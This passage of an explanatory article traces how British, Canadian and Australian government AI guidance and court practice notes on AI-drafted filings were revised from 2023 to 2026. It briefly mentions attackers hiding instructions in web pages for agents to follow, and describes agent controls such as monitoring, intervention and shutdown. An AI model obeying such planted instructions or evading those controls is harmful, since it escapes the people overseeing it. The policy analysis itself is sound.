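# How public bodies have revised their AI guidance as capabilities changed

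## What AI guidance is and how it gets revised

AI guidance is the written advice that governments, courts and professional bodies give people on using or building artificial intelligence. Since 2023 these bodies have issued a lot of guidance and rewritten much of it. In late September 2026 the British government advised its officials to use AI only when necessary, with few prompts and small models, to save energy and money. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, reported that by 1 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had ordered a rewrite, which emphasised using AI responsibly rather than using it less.

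### Soft law and hard law

This kind of advice is soft law, meaning rules or recommendations from an authoritative body that no court enforces directly. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and binding orders, which carry legal penalties for breach. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) counts professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and certification programmes as soft law. Marchant considers their unenforceability a critical weakness, but adds that other parties can enforce them indirectly. An insurer can refuse liability cover to a company without a suitable AI risk management programme, as some insurers did with nanotechnology, and a research funder can require grant recipients to follow a code of conduct.

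Soft law on AI is older than today's chatbots. Tech Monitor reported that a team at Arizona State University counted 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years of that period. Some never reached a first edition. South Korea, for example, began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007, but Marchant notes that no final version appeared online.

Soft law can also harden. An expert group convened by the European Union wrote ethics guidelines for AI in 2019. BIICL, in *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, traces several requirements of the EU's AI Act, a binding regulation of 2024, back to those guidelines, among them the duties on transparency and accountability. (BIICL is the British Institute of International and Comparative Law.)

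Within soft law some instruments bind much more tightly than others. The table runs from the loosest to the tightest.

| Instrument | Who issues it, and for whom | What can happen to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| National framework | A government, mainly for companies | Nothing directly, though customers or a later statute may adopt its terms |
| Staff guidance | A department, for its employees | Ordinary workplace discipline, usually when the employee has also broken a firmer rule, such as one on confidentiality |
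| Professional ethics opinion | A bar association or similar body, for its members | The opinion is advisory, but it interprets conduct rules that a disciplinary body does enforce |
| Mandatory government policy | A central ministry or office, for other departments | The centre can demand a correction or withhold approval for a system |
| Practice note (or practice direction) | A court, for the people who appear before it | The court can reject documents, award costs or refer lawyers for discipline |

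A document's wording is a poor guide to where it falls on this scale. The British government's rules for staff and for online services are full of imperatives. Under its *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services*, for instance, a team that offers the public a chatbot "must" make sure users understand that no human is answering and know how to reach one. An ethics opinion may use "should" almost throughout, yet a lawyer who disregards it risks losing their licence.

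### How a revision is made

Who drafts a revision depends on the instrument. Senior judges usually issue a court's practice notes, an ethics committee writes a professional body's opinions, and a department or central digital office drafts guidance for staff. Drafters of non-binding guidance can mostly choose how widely to consult, whereas an agency making binding rules typically has to publish a proposal and take comments. The British government chose to consult widely on its main handbooks. In the *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (His Majesty's Government), published in January 2024, the government's chief technology officer, David Knott, thanked experts from departments, other public bodies, universities and industry. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, which replaced the framework in February 2025, credited a similar mix of contributors.

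That replacement came under a new title, with a list of what had changed. According to the UK government's own summary, it has new sections on the fields of AI, business cases, team governance and risk management, while guidance and training on building AI systems moved into separate "AI insights" articles and online courses. The move makes later revision easier, because an article is much easier to replace than a handbook. The Playbook opens with ten principles that every civil servant should follow, according to the Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), and principles of that kind seldom need rewording. Detail that goes stale can go in the articles, which come out bi-monthly, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*. One of them, the UK government's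 *AI coding assistants for developers in HMG*, gives Codex, StarCoder2, Llama and GPT-4 as examples of the models in use "at the time of writing", and a list like that dates quickly.

Other revisions overwrite the old text. On GOV.UK, the British government's website, each organisation's publishing team edits its own policy and guidance pages, while GDS looks after a core of "mainstream" pages (*Ask for updates to GOV.UK content*). Under the *GOV.UK content retention and withdrawal archiving policy*, editors should correct outdated guidance in place and start a new page only for a new and distinct need. When an editor publishes a revised draft, it overwrites the live version, according to *Creating and updating pages* (2024), a manual for the site's editors. But when an organisation formally withdraws a document, the text stays online under a notice that it is no longer current.

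When an editor overwrites a page, the page's only account of what changed is the change note, a line or two written by the editor. *Write change notes* requires one when new information means that users have to act differently, or when the editor has removed outdated or misleading advice. Typos, changes of heading or layout, and most broken links need no note. Editors decide for themselves whether an update is substantive, as the site's developers explained in *A clearer interface for "change notes"* (2013), so a sentence of advice can disappear without public notice if an editor considers the change stylistic. Even a careful note only describes the change, and readers who want the earlier wording have to rely on a web archive having saved it.

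A page's "last updated" date can also change when its advice has not. The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) first appeared on 29 June 2023, and its "last updated" date later moved to 29 January 2024. The only update recorded for the later date is a new link to the framework published that month.

Some staff guidance has no public version. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, obtained the Scottish Government's advice on chatbots through a freedom of information request, and Villegas (2025) described it in *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT*. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct the version history (the dated sequence of editions) of such a document.

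### Five triggers

A trigger is the event or pressure that causes a revision. Five kinds account for most of the changes to AI guidance.

- Incident: a public failure exposes a gap in the rules. In a US injury suit that Roberto Mata filed in 2022, the lawyers used ChatGPT to draft a motion that contained invented cases and quotations, as Training Journal's *Generative AI rollout in government* recounts.
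- New capability: AI becomes able to do something that the existing text ignores or rules out, as when chatbots gained the ability to search the web.
- Newly supplied tool: the issuer gives its own people an approved system, and advice that assumed they were using public websites no longer fits. British government communicators began building one such system, Assist, in 2023, and the Government Communications report *The People Factor* describes it as the first generative AI tool to win approval for use across the UK government.
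- Scheduled review: the issuer sets a date in advance. CDDO's *The use of generative AI in government* (2023) promised a review of the new staff guidance after six months. (CDDO was the Central Digital and Data Office.)
- Political direction: a minister, a president or a new administration wants something different from the same technology, as Narayan did in the British case.

A revision can have several triggers. Often a scheduled review prompts it and a new capability determines what changes, and issuers do not always explain which mattered more. The difference is still important because only some revisions respond to what AI can do. Narayan attributed the rewrite to the government's ambition to spread AI through the public sector, a reason that would have applied equally to weaker models.

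### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. Marchant applies it to AI, writing that the pace of development "far exceeds the capability of any traditional regulatory system to keep up". AI is also hard to regulate because it cuts across industries and the jurisdictions of many agencies, and because it raises worries, such as biased algorithms and unemployment, that fall outside the health, safety and environmental risks regulators usually handle. Governments also fear holding back an industry in which they compete with one another. As a result, some uses of a new technology fall under obsolete rules or none at all.

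Marchant expected soft law to fill much of this gap, as a "second best solution", because issuers can revise it relatively quickly and without formal rulemaking. In the same 2019 paper, Marchant predicted that no comprehensive regulation of AI would arrive for some time, which fits fairly well with the EU's AI Act following five years later. The claim about speed is harder to assess, because a department that can amend a page in an afternoon may usually wait much longer before doing so. The relevant measure is lag, the time between a capability becoming publicly available and a given document being revised to account for it, and version histories are useful evidence of it.

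Some lawyers, however, think that law can keep up with technology. Fairfield argues in a book on law and technology that it can, because law is itself a "social technology" for regulating behaviour as tools change. On this view, much of the delay is deliberate, because lawyers and judges think that early law would be a mistake and wait, often for years, for a technology to mature.

Waiting can make a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Environmental regulation is "often stuck in catch-up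 mode" for much the same reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review.

Collingridge's best-known remedy was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse once they discover a mistake. He also urged them to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on a single one. Guidance on a web page is easy to correct, but the dilemma concerns control of the technology itself. A department that has bought an AI assistant, and whose staff have rearranged their work around it, can reword its advice in a day and may still need years to change what people do. The problem is greater for a government that publishes voluntary advice to companies whose products are already on sale around the world.

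### The kinds of AI that guidance had to cover

Most of the documents concern generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. The earliest focused mainly on one kind. The 2024 British framework concentrated on large language models because, Knott wrote, they had received the most attention and had the most immediate use in government.

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produces a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A basic chatbot writes a plausible continuation of the text without looking anything up, so it can produce a correctly formatted citation to a legal case that does not exist. False output that a system presents as fact is called a hallucination. Early guidance on these chatbots mainly told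 users to check the output and not to enter confidential information. The UK government, for example, warned civil servants never to "put sensitive information or personal data into" these tools.

Tools that search and cite first look for relevant documents, on the web or in a private collection such as a legal database, then pass them to the language model, which writes an answer with references. This makes invented sources rarer, but a real source may still not support the sentence that cites it, and a user who checks only that the source exists will miss the error. Early guidance commonly warned that chatbots have no information about events after their training, and this warning applies less to tools that can search.

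A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, often trying one approach and then switching to another. This improves results on mathematics, programming and other tasks with many steps, but it takes more time and computing power. Companies offer quick and slow versions side by side (Koopman's report mentions GPT Instant and GPT Thinking), so guidance on which model to choose now involves time and computing power as well as accuracy.

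An AI agent plans and takes actions with limited human supervision. Given a goal, it might open files, run code, fill in a form or send a message, then use the result to decide on the next step. Advice to check AI output before using it doesn't help if the agent has already acted, for example by sending an email. People writing guidance for agents have to consider instead which accounts the agent may access, which actions need a person's approval, and who can stop it. Agents also read material from strangers, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message in the hope that the agent will follow them.

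One product may now combine several of these kinds. *Google Gemini*, a guide from the British environment department Defra, describes an assistant that answers questions, edits documents, creates images, holds spoken conversations and works with a user's Gmail and Google Drive. A rule about "chatbots" can end up applying to software that has kept its name but gained a search engine and access to someone's inbox.

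## Rules for civil servants in Britain, Canada and Australia

### Britain's first note and the framework that replaced it

The UK government first advised officials on chatbots in June 2023, seven months after the launch of ChatGPT. Most of the advice concerned what staff typed into the tools. They could not enter personal or sensitive data, or anything that would reveal the government's unannounced intentions. The government accepted that ChatGPT could write a paper on a change of policy, but staff could not ask for one, because they would first have to type in the new position. They also needed the owner's consent before having a chatbot analyse a data set.

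Both bans were based on the government's lack of control over these public websites, not on how well a chatbot could write or calculate. In one approved example, analysts searched reports on obstetric care for patterns, using a tool on a government server and data that identified no patients. A department with its own secure chatbot would therefore have little reason to keep the ban on using chatbots to draft policy.

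Within those limits the government was fairly open to staff using chatbots. It told them to be curious as well as "cautious and circumspect". They could sign up with their official email addresses and use a chatbot to read up on an unfamiliar subject or summarise a published article, as long as they checked the facts elsewhere. Anyone who used a chatbot's text was supposed to cite the tool in a footnote.

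The UK government followed the note with the *Generative AI Framework* on 18 January 2024, a few weeks after the promised six-month review was due. The note was for any official who might want to try ChatGPT, while the framework was for people "planning or developing a generative AI solution". Much of the framework explains how to assemble a team, run a procurement and choose a model, none of which the note had covered.

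Knott, the chief technology officer, called the framework "necessarily incomplete and dynamic" and promised to update it frequently. But its GOV.UK page lists no amendment between publication and withdrawal. The changes came in a replacement, published almost 13 months after the framework.

### What changed in the Playbook

When the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* replaced the framework in February 2025, officials gave a technical reason. The introduction to the Government Digital Service's *AI Insights*, the series of articles that accompanies the Playbook, attributes the new edition to fast change in the technology and wider use of it by departments. Ministers had a political reason as well. A month earlier the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which presents AI as a source of economic growth and better public services. At the launch the technology secretary,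 Peter Kyle, urged specialists to put AI to work "at whiplash speed", as quoted in UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes AI playbook for public services*. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

The ten principles survived with light rewording, but several rules beneath them changed.

| Subject | Framework, January 2024 | Playbook, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI, mainly large language models | All forms of AI, with a passage on agents |
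| Uses to avoid | Six: fully automated decisions, high-risk applications, tasks needing very fast responses, tasks needing high accuracy, decisions where every step needs explaining, and fields with little training data | Two: fully automated decisions and high-risk applications |
| Human checks | A qualified person reviews the output, and people validate every decision it feeds into | People validate high-risk decisions that AI influences |
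| Strategic decisions | Generative AI should not replace strategic decision making | The matching principle has no such sentence |
| Publishing details of algorithms | A transparency standard offers a common format | Central departments, and other bodies in its scope, must use the standard |
| Short memory | A listed limitation: the model may lose track of a long conversation | Not listed |

The change to human checks is probably the most important. The framework required a person to validate even minor decisions for which a team had used a language model to summarise evidence, whereas the Playbook requires this only for high-risk decisions.

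The rules are looser partly because the Playbook covers more than generative AI. It gives automatic passport control at airports as an example of useful AI, and passport gates could not operate if a person had to validate every decision. The old warning about slow responses suited language models but made little sense for the gates' face-recognition software. The Playbook still lists accuracy and explainability as limitations, though it no longer tells teams to avoid uses that depend on them. It does not keep the old list even for generative AI, so the looser rules also apply to chatbots.

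None of this appears in the Playbook's update log, which lists additions and moves but not the deleted warning or the narrower rule on human checks.

Some passages became more cautious. The framework advised teams to be open to using generative AI. The Playbook keeps that advice and adds that they should also be open to concluding that an established technology would solve the problem better. Under its first principle, the Playbook states that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", whereas the framework had said only that language models "don't inherently possess contextual awareness". The new statement was already doubtful when it appeared in February 2025, because several companies were selling reasoning models by then.

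The government was quicker to notice web search, recording in the framework that ChatGPT, Bard and Bing had gained access to live internet data as of October 2023, three months before publication. It also predicted that chatbots would soon be built into everyday software. A year later the Playbook listed examples, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and a tool in Adobe Photoshop.

### British advice on agents and later additions

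The Playbook's passage on agents is mostly descriptive. Its example is an order-processing system in which some agents collect prices and another fetches a new price if the stored one looks old. The Playbook presents this as a simpler way to build powerful systems, because the model works out for itself how to reach the goal. The passage sets out no controls for this approach.

Ten weeks later, on 22 April 2025, the UK government published more detailed advice, adding four papers on agents to its *AI Insights* series. The most practical for ordinary departments covers agents that staff set up themselves. Office software now often lets a user describe a task in plain language, such as compiling a weekly report and emailing it to colleagues, and then carries it out on a schedule. No programmer is involved, so the usual checks on new software can easily miss these agents.

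In the current text of that paper, part of the UK government's *AI Insights*, DSIT names three main worries: leaks of users' data, critical decisions made without a human expert, and a spread of unauthorised agents doing unknown things with that data. Its safeguards follow the life of an agent:

- Before building one, staff should have a business reason for it, and beginners should stick to simple, measurable and predictable tasks.
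- Before it touches live data, someone should validate that it is safe, and a manager or responsible officer should approve it in writing.
- Once approved, it goes into an internal inventory with a detailed description, so that administrators can see how many agents they have and what each one does.
- While it runs, staff should monitor it and audit whether it still behaves as described.

Two details in the paper show how agents differ from chatbots. A department may reasonably forbid an agent to email its reports to a mailing list, because the person who set it up cannot know who is on the list at any given time. An agent's behaviour can also change when the supplier updates the underlying model, even if nobody in the department has touched the agent. Written approval therefore covers the agent only as it behaved when approved, and only monitoring will catch later changes. The paper has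 no procedure for stopping an agent that goes wrong.

The online copy is dated 13 March 2026. The introduction to the series has the same date, yet in it the Government Digital Service (GDS) still describes the first articles as forthcoming, so the date probably marks a change of format. An earlier PDF from the UK government's *AI Insights* has the same passage on how much autonomy these agents can have, but this does not show whether every safeguard dates back to April 2025.

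A paper on coding assistants followed on 5 June 2025, and by 18 December the change log of the UK government's *AI Insights* (2025) also listed papers on managing old digital files, systems that retrieve documents before answering, and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). That makes eight new papers in ten months, when the promise was one every two months. Breaking the guidance into articles made it quicker to extend, but the additions are mostly about new subjects, and the log lists no revisions to existing papers.

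The Government Digital Service (GDS) was meanwhile moving its advice to a new website. Its *Guidance for AI adoption* dates the launch of the AI Knowledge Hub to May 2025 and that of a new *Data and AI Ethics Framework* to January 2026, although the UK government's copy of the framework is dated 18 December 2025. The framework covers any public-sector project that uses data or AI. GDS also planned an April 2026 revision of the Playbook's chapter on buying AI.

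By July 2026 the hub had a set of short how-to pages that, according to the UK government's *How-tos and resources*, "complement and update" the Playbook. One covered using AI ethically and sustainably. Several, including those on governance, law and security, were labelled "draft from playbook", and the procurement page was still a draft. The government was in effect rewriting its handbook page by page, a less formal process than publishing a new edition.

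### The reversal of autumn 2026

That same month, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped DSIT, which had published the Playbook, and gave the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings for the first time, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*.

The press discovered the page on sustainable use in late September. Haslam (2026), in *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*, described it as draft guidance, and the surviving text of *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, by the Government Digital Service (GDS), is also labelled a draft. The headlines picked up a remark in brackets, "you don't need to say thankyou", which GDS had added to its advice that staff use as few prompts as possible.

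GDS also asked staff to consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine would do the job. If they needed AI, they should pick the smallest model that met their needs, such as Gemini Flash instead of Gemini Pro, or GPT Instant instead of GPT Thinking. Prompts should be short, clear and direct. Staff who used Microsoft Copilot could ignore the advice on models, because Copilot did not let them choose one.

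GDS gave no figures for how much energy these measures would save, so a reader could not tell whether skipping a thank-you mattered as much as choosing a smaller model. Some of the advice also conflicted with guidance earlier on the same page, where GDS told staff to check AI output by asking for sources and confirming figures, which usually takes more prompts. The quick models GDS preferred also tend to do worse on problems with many steps, and an official may not know beforehand that a question needs them.

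Kanishka Narayan ordered the change about a week after the guidance came out. According to Koopman, he wrote on X that the environment and running costs mattered, but so did spreading AI through the public sector. He added that officials were reviewing similar pages "to reflect the fullness of our ambition for the UK".

Most of the new version's advice on responsible use was already in the earlier draft. Koopman reported that the updated page made officials responsible for their work, told them to check for errors and bias, and warned them to protect sensitive information and use their departments' own systems. The earlier draft includes all of these points, and the sentence "You are responsible for any content or decisions you make using AI" is identical in both versions. The rewrite seems mainly to have cut or toned down the half of the page about sustainability.

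The advice the minister found out of step with government ambitions was also much older than the page. Since January 2024 the government had told teams to use generative AI "only when relevant, appropriate, and proportionate" and to choose the most suitable and sustainable option. The Playbook repeated this for all AI in 2025, alongside Peter Kyle's call for whiplash speed. The principle attracted little notice for two and a half years, but became a political problem once GDS turned it into instructions that a newspaper could quote, with product names and a joke about manners.

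The British government changed the web page quickly once a minister wanted it changed. Officials announced no new evidence on energy use with the rewrite.

### Canada

Canada already had binding rules on automated decisions when chatbots arrived. Since 2019 the Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how the federal government is run, wrote the directive. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

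The Secretariat published its *Guide on the use of generative AI* in September 2023 as advice to supplement the directive. It encouraged departments to explore the tools, but told them to weigh the risks first and to limit use to cases where they could manage those risks. Its principles spell FASTER: fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. A department that wants to use a language model to help decide benefit applications, for example, must still comply with the directive.

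This division of labour made the Canadian guide easier to revise. A second version came out in February 2024, five months after the first, and kept the title and the FASTER principles. The Secretariat had also contributed to Britain's framework, which appeared a few weeks earlier. After that, Canada continued to add material around the guide instead of replacing it. In March 2025 the government published a strategy for AI across the federal public service, and in January 2026 it published a separate guide to departments' responsibilities.

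### Australia

Australia started with advice much like Britain's, then went further towards mandatory rules. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets digital policy for the federal government, issued interim guidance on public generative AI tools in July 2023 and revised it that November. The guidance gave staff two rules to remember. They should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions, and they should assume that anything they typed into a public tool could become public.

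Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, version 1.1, took effect on 1 September 2024. It was mandatory for most federal departments and agencies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. Each agency had 90 days to name an official accountable for carrying out the policy, and six months to publish a statement explaining how it used AI. The policy strongly recommended training for all staff but did not require it.

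Under version 1.1 of Australia's policy on government use of AI, an agency could comply by appointing one person and publishing one document. Version 2.0, in force from 15 December 2025, made training compulsory and added duties that apply to individual projects. Agencies must now set out a strategic position on adopting AI, keep an internal register of their uses, and make a named person accountable for each one. They must also assess the impact of uses within the policy's scope.

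Between the two versions, in July 2025, the DTA published a technical standard for teams that build or buy AI systems. It covers a system's design, testing, deployment and decommissioning. An addendum in June 2026 extended the standard to agents, with controls that include monitoring, intervention and shutdown. Monitoring lets staff see what an agent is doing during a task. Intervention lets a person pause or redirect it partway, for example before it sends an email or changes a record. Shutdown ends its work altogether, which may also mean withdrawing its access to accounts so that nothing continues in the background.

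The British paper on agents that staff build for themselves also calls for monitoring, but focuses on the steps before launch: justifying the agent, validating it and signing it off. These steps suit a small agent that produces a weekly report. They protect less well against a more capable agent in a situation nobody tested, where being able to stop the agent matters more.

### Two patterns in the revisions

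The British texts only partly support the common account that governments moved from caution to adoption. The 2023 note already encouraged staff to explore, and the 2025 Playbook warned more firmly than the framework had that AI might be the wrong tool. Warnings did become fewer between 2024 and 2025, especially about human checks, but the government's expectations of people who had not yet used AI changed more. In 2023 officials were free to ignore chatbots, but by October 2026 a minister regarded advice to use them only when necessary as a failure of ambition. Australia's rules now include a similar expectation, requiring agencies to take a position on adoption.

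Governments also tightened their controls on AI while encouraging its use more. The Australian policy that calls for a position on adoption also requires the register and the impact assessments, and Britain's rule on written approval for agents came from a department that was enthusiastically promoting them. Departments that expect many more uses of AI have more reason to keep count of them.

Australia clearly moved from advice to mandatory requirements, issuing its first binding policy about 14 months after its interim guidance began. Britain has made this move only in part. The duty to publish details of algorithms became stricter between the framework and the Playbook. Teams must also get approval for digital spending above £100,000 on anything public-facing and above £1 million on anything else, but those thresholds were written for all technology, not AI specifically. The safeguards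 for agents are still things that staff "should" do, and DSIT left the procedures to each department. Canada went in the opposite order, issuing its binding directive four years before its advice on generative AI.

In all three countries, the firmest obligations fall on organisations, which must name an official, file an assessment or publish a record. A central office can check whether a department has done these things, but it is much harder to check whether an official read a chatbot's summary carefully before passing it on. The three governments still rely mainly on advice to get officials to read carefully.

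## Court rules for lawyers after invented citations

Courts are better placed than government departments to discover that someone has not checked a chatbot's work, because a lawyer's opponent has good reason to look up each case the lawyer cites. Courts can also punish carelessness, and American judges did so before most courts had any rule on AI.

### How an invented case reaches a judge

In common law countries, lawyers support an argument by citing earlier judgments, each with a reference that lets a reader find the full text. A hallucinated reference usually has believable party names, a real court, and a volume and page number in the right format, so it looks correct until someone tries to find the judgment.

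*Mata v Avianca* made the problem widely known. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for the legal research. Schwartz did not understand that it could invent cases, according to Steptoe's *Judge Castel sanctions lawyers who submitted fake cases generated by ChatGPT*. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document, and they filed it in a New York federal court on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers questioned whether the cases it cited existed. In April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the cases, and they filed what looked like the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. They began to admit the truth only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered one of them to explain why he should not be punished.

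On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of one of six nonexistent opinions, and to enclose the fake opinion (ABA Journal, *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*). Much of the penalty was for the cover-up. In the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order*, Castel (2023) found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and misleading the court, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

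Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already required lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before signing a court document, so Castel did not need a rule about AI. Looking up the six cases would have taken a few minutes.

### Orders from individual American judges

Some judges still wanted a specific rule. On 30 May 2023, before Castel had ruled, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas required lawyers in every case to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Other judges wrote their own versions.

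The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, describes two later examples. Since September 2024, a rule covering the whole Northern District of Texas has required anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, and the judge can ask which parts were prepared with it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, in Pennsylvania, went further by requiring anyone who files a document in one of Arteaga's cases, with or without a lawyer, to disclose the use of generative AI, identify the passages it produced, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that every citation is accurate.

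Starr wanted lawyers to certify that someone had checked the text, whereas the Texas district rule requires them only to disclose how they produced it. A lawyer can comply with the district rule and still cite a case that does not exist. Arteaga asked for both certification and disclosure, which requires some record-keeping because few people remember which sentences of a much-edited brief came from a chatbot.

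Because judges issued separate orders, lawyers also had to look up each judge's requirements. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a single certification rule for its own cases in November 2023, took comments from lawyers, and dropped the proposal in June 2024.

### England after *Ayinde*

In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, decided on 6 June 2025, the English High Court dealt with invented citations in two cases that it heard together. Dame Victoria Sharp, president of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson gave the judgment. In the first case, a homeless man was challenging his council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision about him. His barrister's submissions cited five nonexistent cases and misstated the effect of a statute, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI use in the legal industry* (2025). The second case was an £89.4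 million claim against Qatar National Bank. New Law Journal reported that a solicitor in that case had relied on his own client's research, which included 18 fake cases.

The barrister said she might have searched on Google or Safari without realising that the results included summaries written by AI. Whether or not that happened in her case, lawyers can now receive AI-written statements of law without opening a chatbot, and rules about chatbots may not cover this.

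Sharp and Johnson referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. Regulators had already published guidance on AI, but the judges found that publishing it "on its own is insufficient", as quoted by Kingsley Napley, the law firm that represented the law centre in the first case. They asked the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Inns of Court to consider urgently what more to do to make lawyers follow the guidance. They warned that in future cases they would examine whether the leaders of the profession had met their responsibilities.

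By then the Civil Justice Council was already working on rules. According to its page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, it had agreed to set up a working group in January 2025, so *Ayinde* did not prompt the project. But the group's interim report, published in February 2026, drew heavily on the judgment.

In that report the group argued against requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in statements of case, which set out what each side alleges, and skeleton arguments, which outline the legal submissions. Its first reason was that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers may soon struggle to tell when they have used it. It also expected a disclosure rule to cause arguments about which uses count and to give judges more questions to answer. The group's members disagreed about legal research software. One English firm, Garfield Law, already produces simple claims with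 an AI platform under the supervision of human solicitors. If a firm like that had to disclose AI use, the disclosure would appear on every document and judges would learn very little from it. The group preferred that a named lawyer take professional responsibility for each document, however it was written.

Witness statements were different because witnesses are supposed to give their own account. The group first proposed that lawyers declare they had not used AI to prepare statements for trial, as Legal Futures reported in *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. Respondents to the consultation worried that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

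The final report, published at the end of October 2026, has 15 recommendations. It keeps the declaration, but the witness of fact would now make it, stating that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. The group stressed that it was concerned with the result, not the tool, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). A witness could therefore dictate a statement to transcription software and sign the declaration honestly. Lawyers would not have to make a general disclosure or name their tools. The group also rejected a requirement to ask the court's permission before using AI, according to Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026).

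Expert witnesses would have to declare any AI that generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Days after the report appeared, the group's deputy chair, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, told a conference of expert witnesses to start disclosing AI use immediately, as So (2026) reported in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*. In a family case earlier that year, a social worker had used Microsoft Copilot to help write assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for the children. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and gave it little weight.

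None of the council's recommendations is a rule yet, 21 months after the council first agreed to look at the question. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to draft a practice direction. In Northern Ireland, which has its own courts, the Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, has issued a practice direction on AI for all civil proceedings, according to Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI in civil proceedings*.

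The English proposals leave out people who represent themselves. They have no regulator, and a chatbot may be the only help they can get, so the council was reluctant to discourage them from using one. A compulsory declaration might at least alert the judge to possible errors, but some litigants would ignore it. The group had no mandate to settle the matter, and in October it asked the council to address the issue urgently.

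### New South Wales: a ban rewritten before it began

The Supreme Court of New South Wales moved faster and was much stricter. Its chief justice, Andrew Bell, issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 on 21 November 2024, effective 3 February 2025. The state's District Court adopted it in December, and its *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) reproduces the first version.

Bell divided uses of generative AI by the kind of material involved:

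- Nobody could put certain restricted information into any generative AI program. This covered material under a suppression order, documents obtained by subpoena, and anything that one side had been compelled to hand over for use only in that case.
- AI could not write the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or strengthen, weaken or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each of these documents had to state that AI had not been used in this way.
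- Experts needed the court's permission before using AI to draft any part of a report. The application had to identify the program and its version, and an expert who got permission had to keep a record of prompts and settings.
- Lawyers could write submissions with AI, but had to confirm in the text that every case and statute they cited existed, was accurate and was relevant. They could not use generative AI to check.

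Bell exempted some software from the rules, including spelling correctors, transcription, and search engines that return a list of websites. Search engines that write a personalised answer were not exempt. Bell drew that distinction seven months before *Ayinde*, and it matches the English barrister's explanation. The rules were less clear about legal research tools. Bell named Westlaw Precision and a Lexis product as examples of generative AI, but exempted dedicated legal research software that uses AI to search judgments and legislation. A lawyer using one of these products would have had to work out which of its functions were exempt.

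The ban on restricted information drew the most complaints, because it applied even to private systems that law firms had bought or built to keep client data confidential. Bell defended it at a briefing for the profession on 2 December 2024, which Neilson (2024) described in *'Not a substitute'*. Bell worried that information from one lawsuit would remain in the system and emerge when another lawyer used it for a different case. This can happen if the supplier trains a later model on users' conversations, or if the software keeps all of a firm's documents in a shared store, but not simply because a language model took part in a conversation. Contracts and software design can prevent both. Bell seems to have accepted this, saying that he was "certainly open to persuasion" and would not object if the data could be quarantined.

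The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) was amended on 28 January 2025, six days before it took effect.

| Subject | November 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted information | Banned from every generative AI program | Allowed if the lawyer is satisfied that the supplier must keep it confidential, that it will serve only that case, and that nobody will train a model on it |
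| Chronologies | Outside the definition of generative AI | Inside the definition, but a listed permitted use |
| Translation | Not mentioned | Exempt, like transcription |
| Summarising documents, preparing briefs | Mentioned generally as things AI can help with | Listed as permitted uses |
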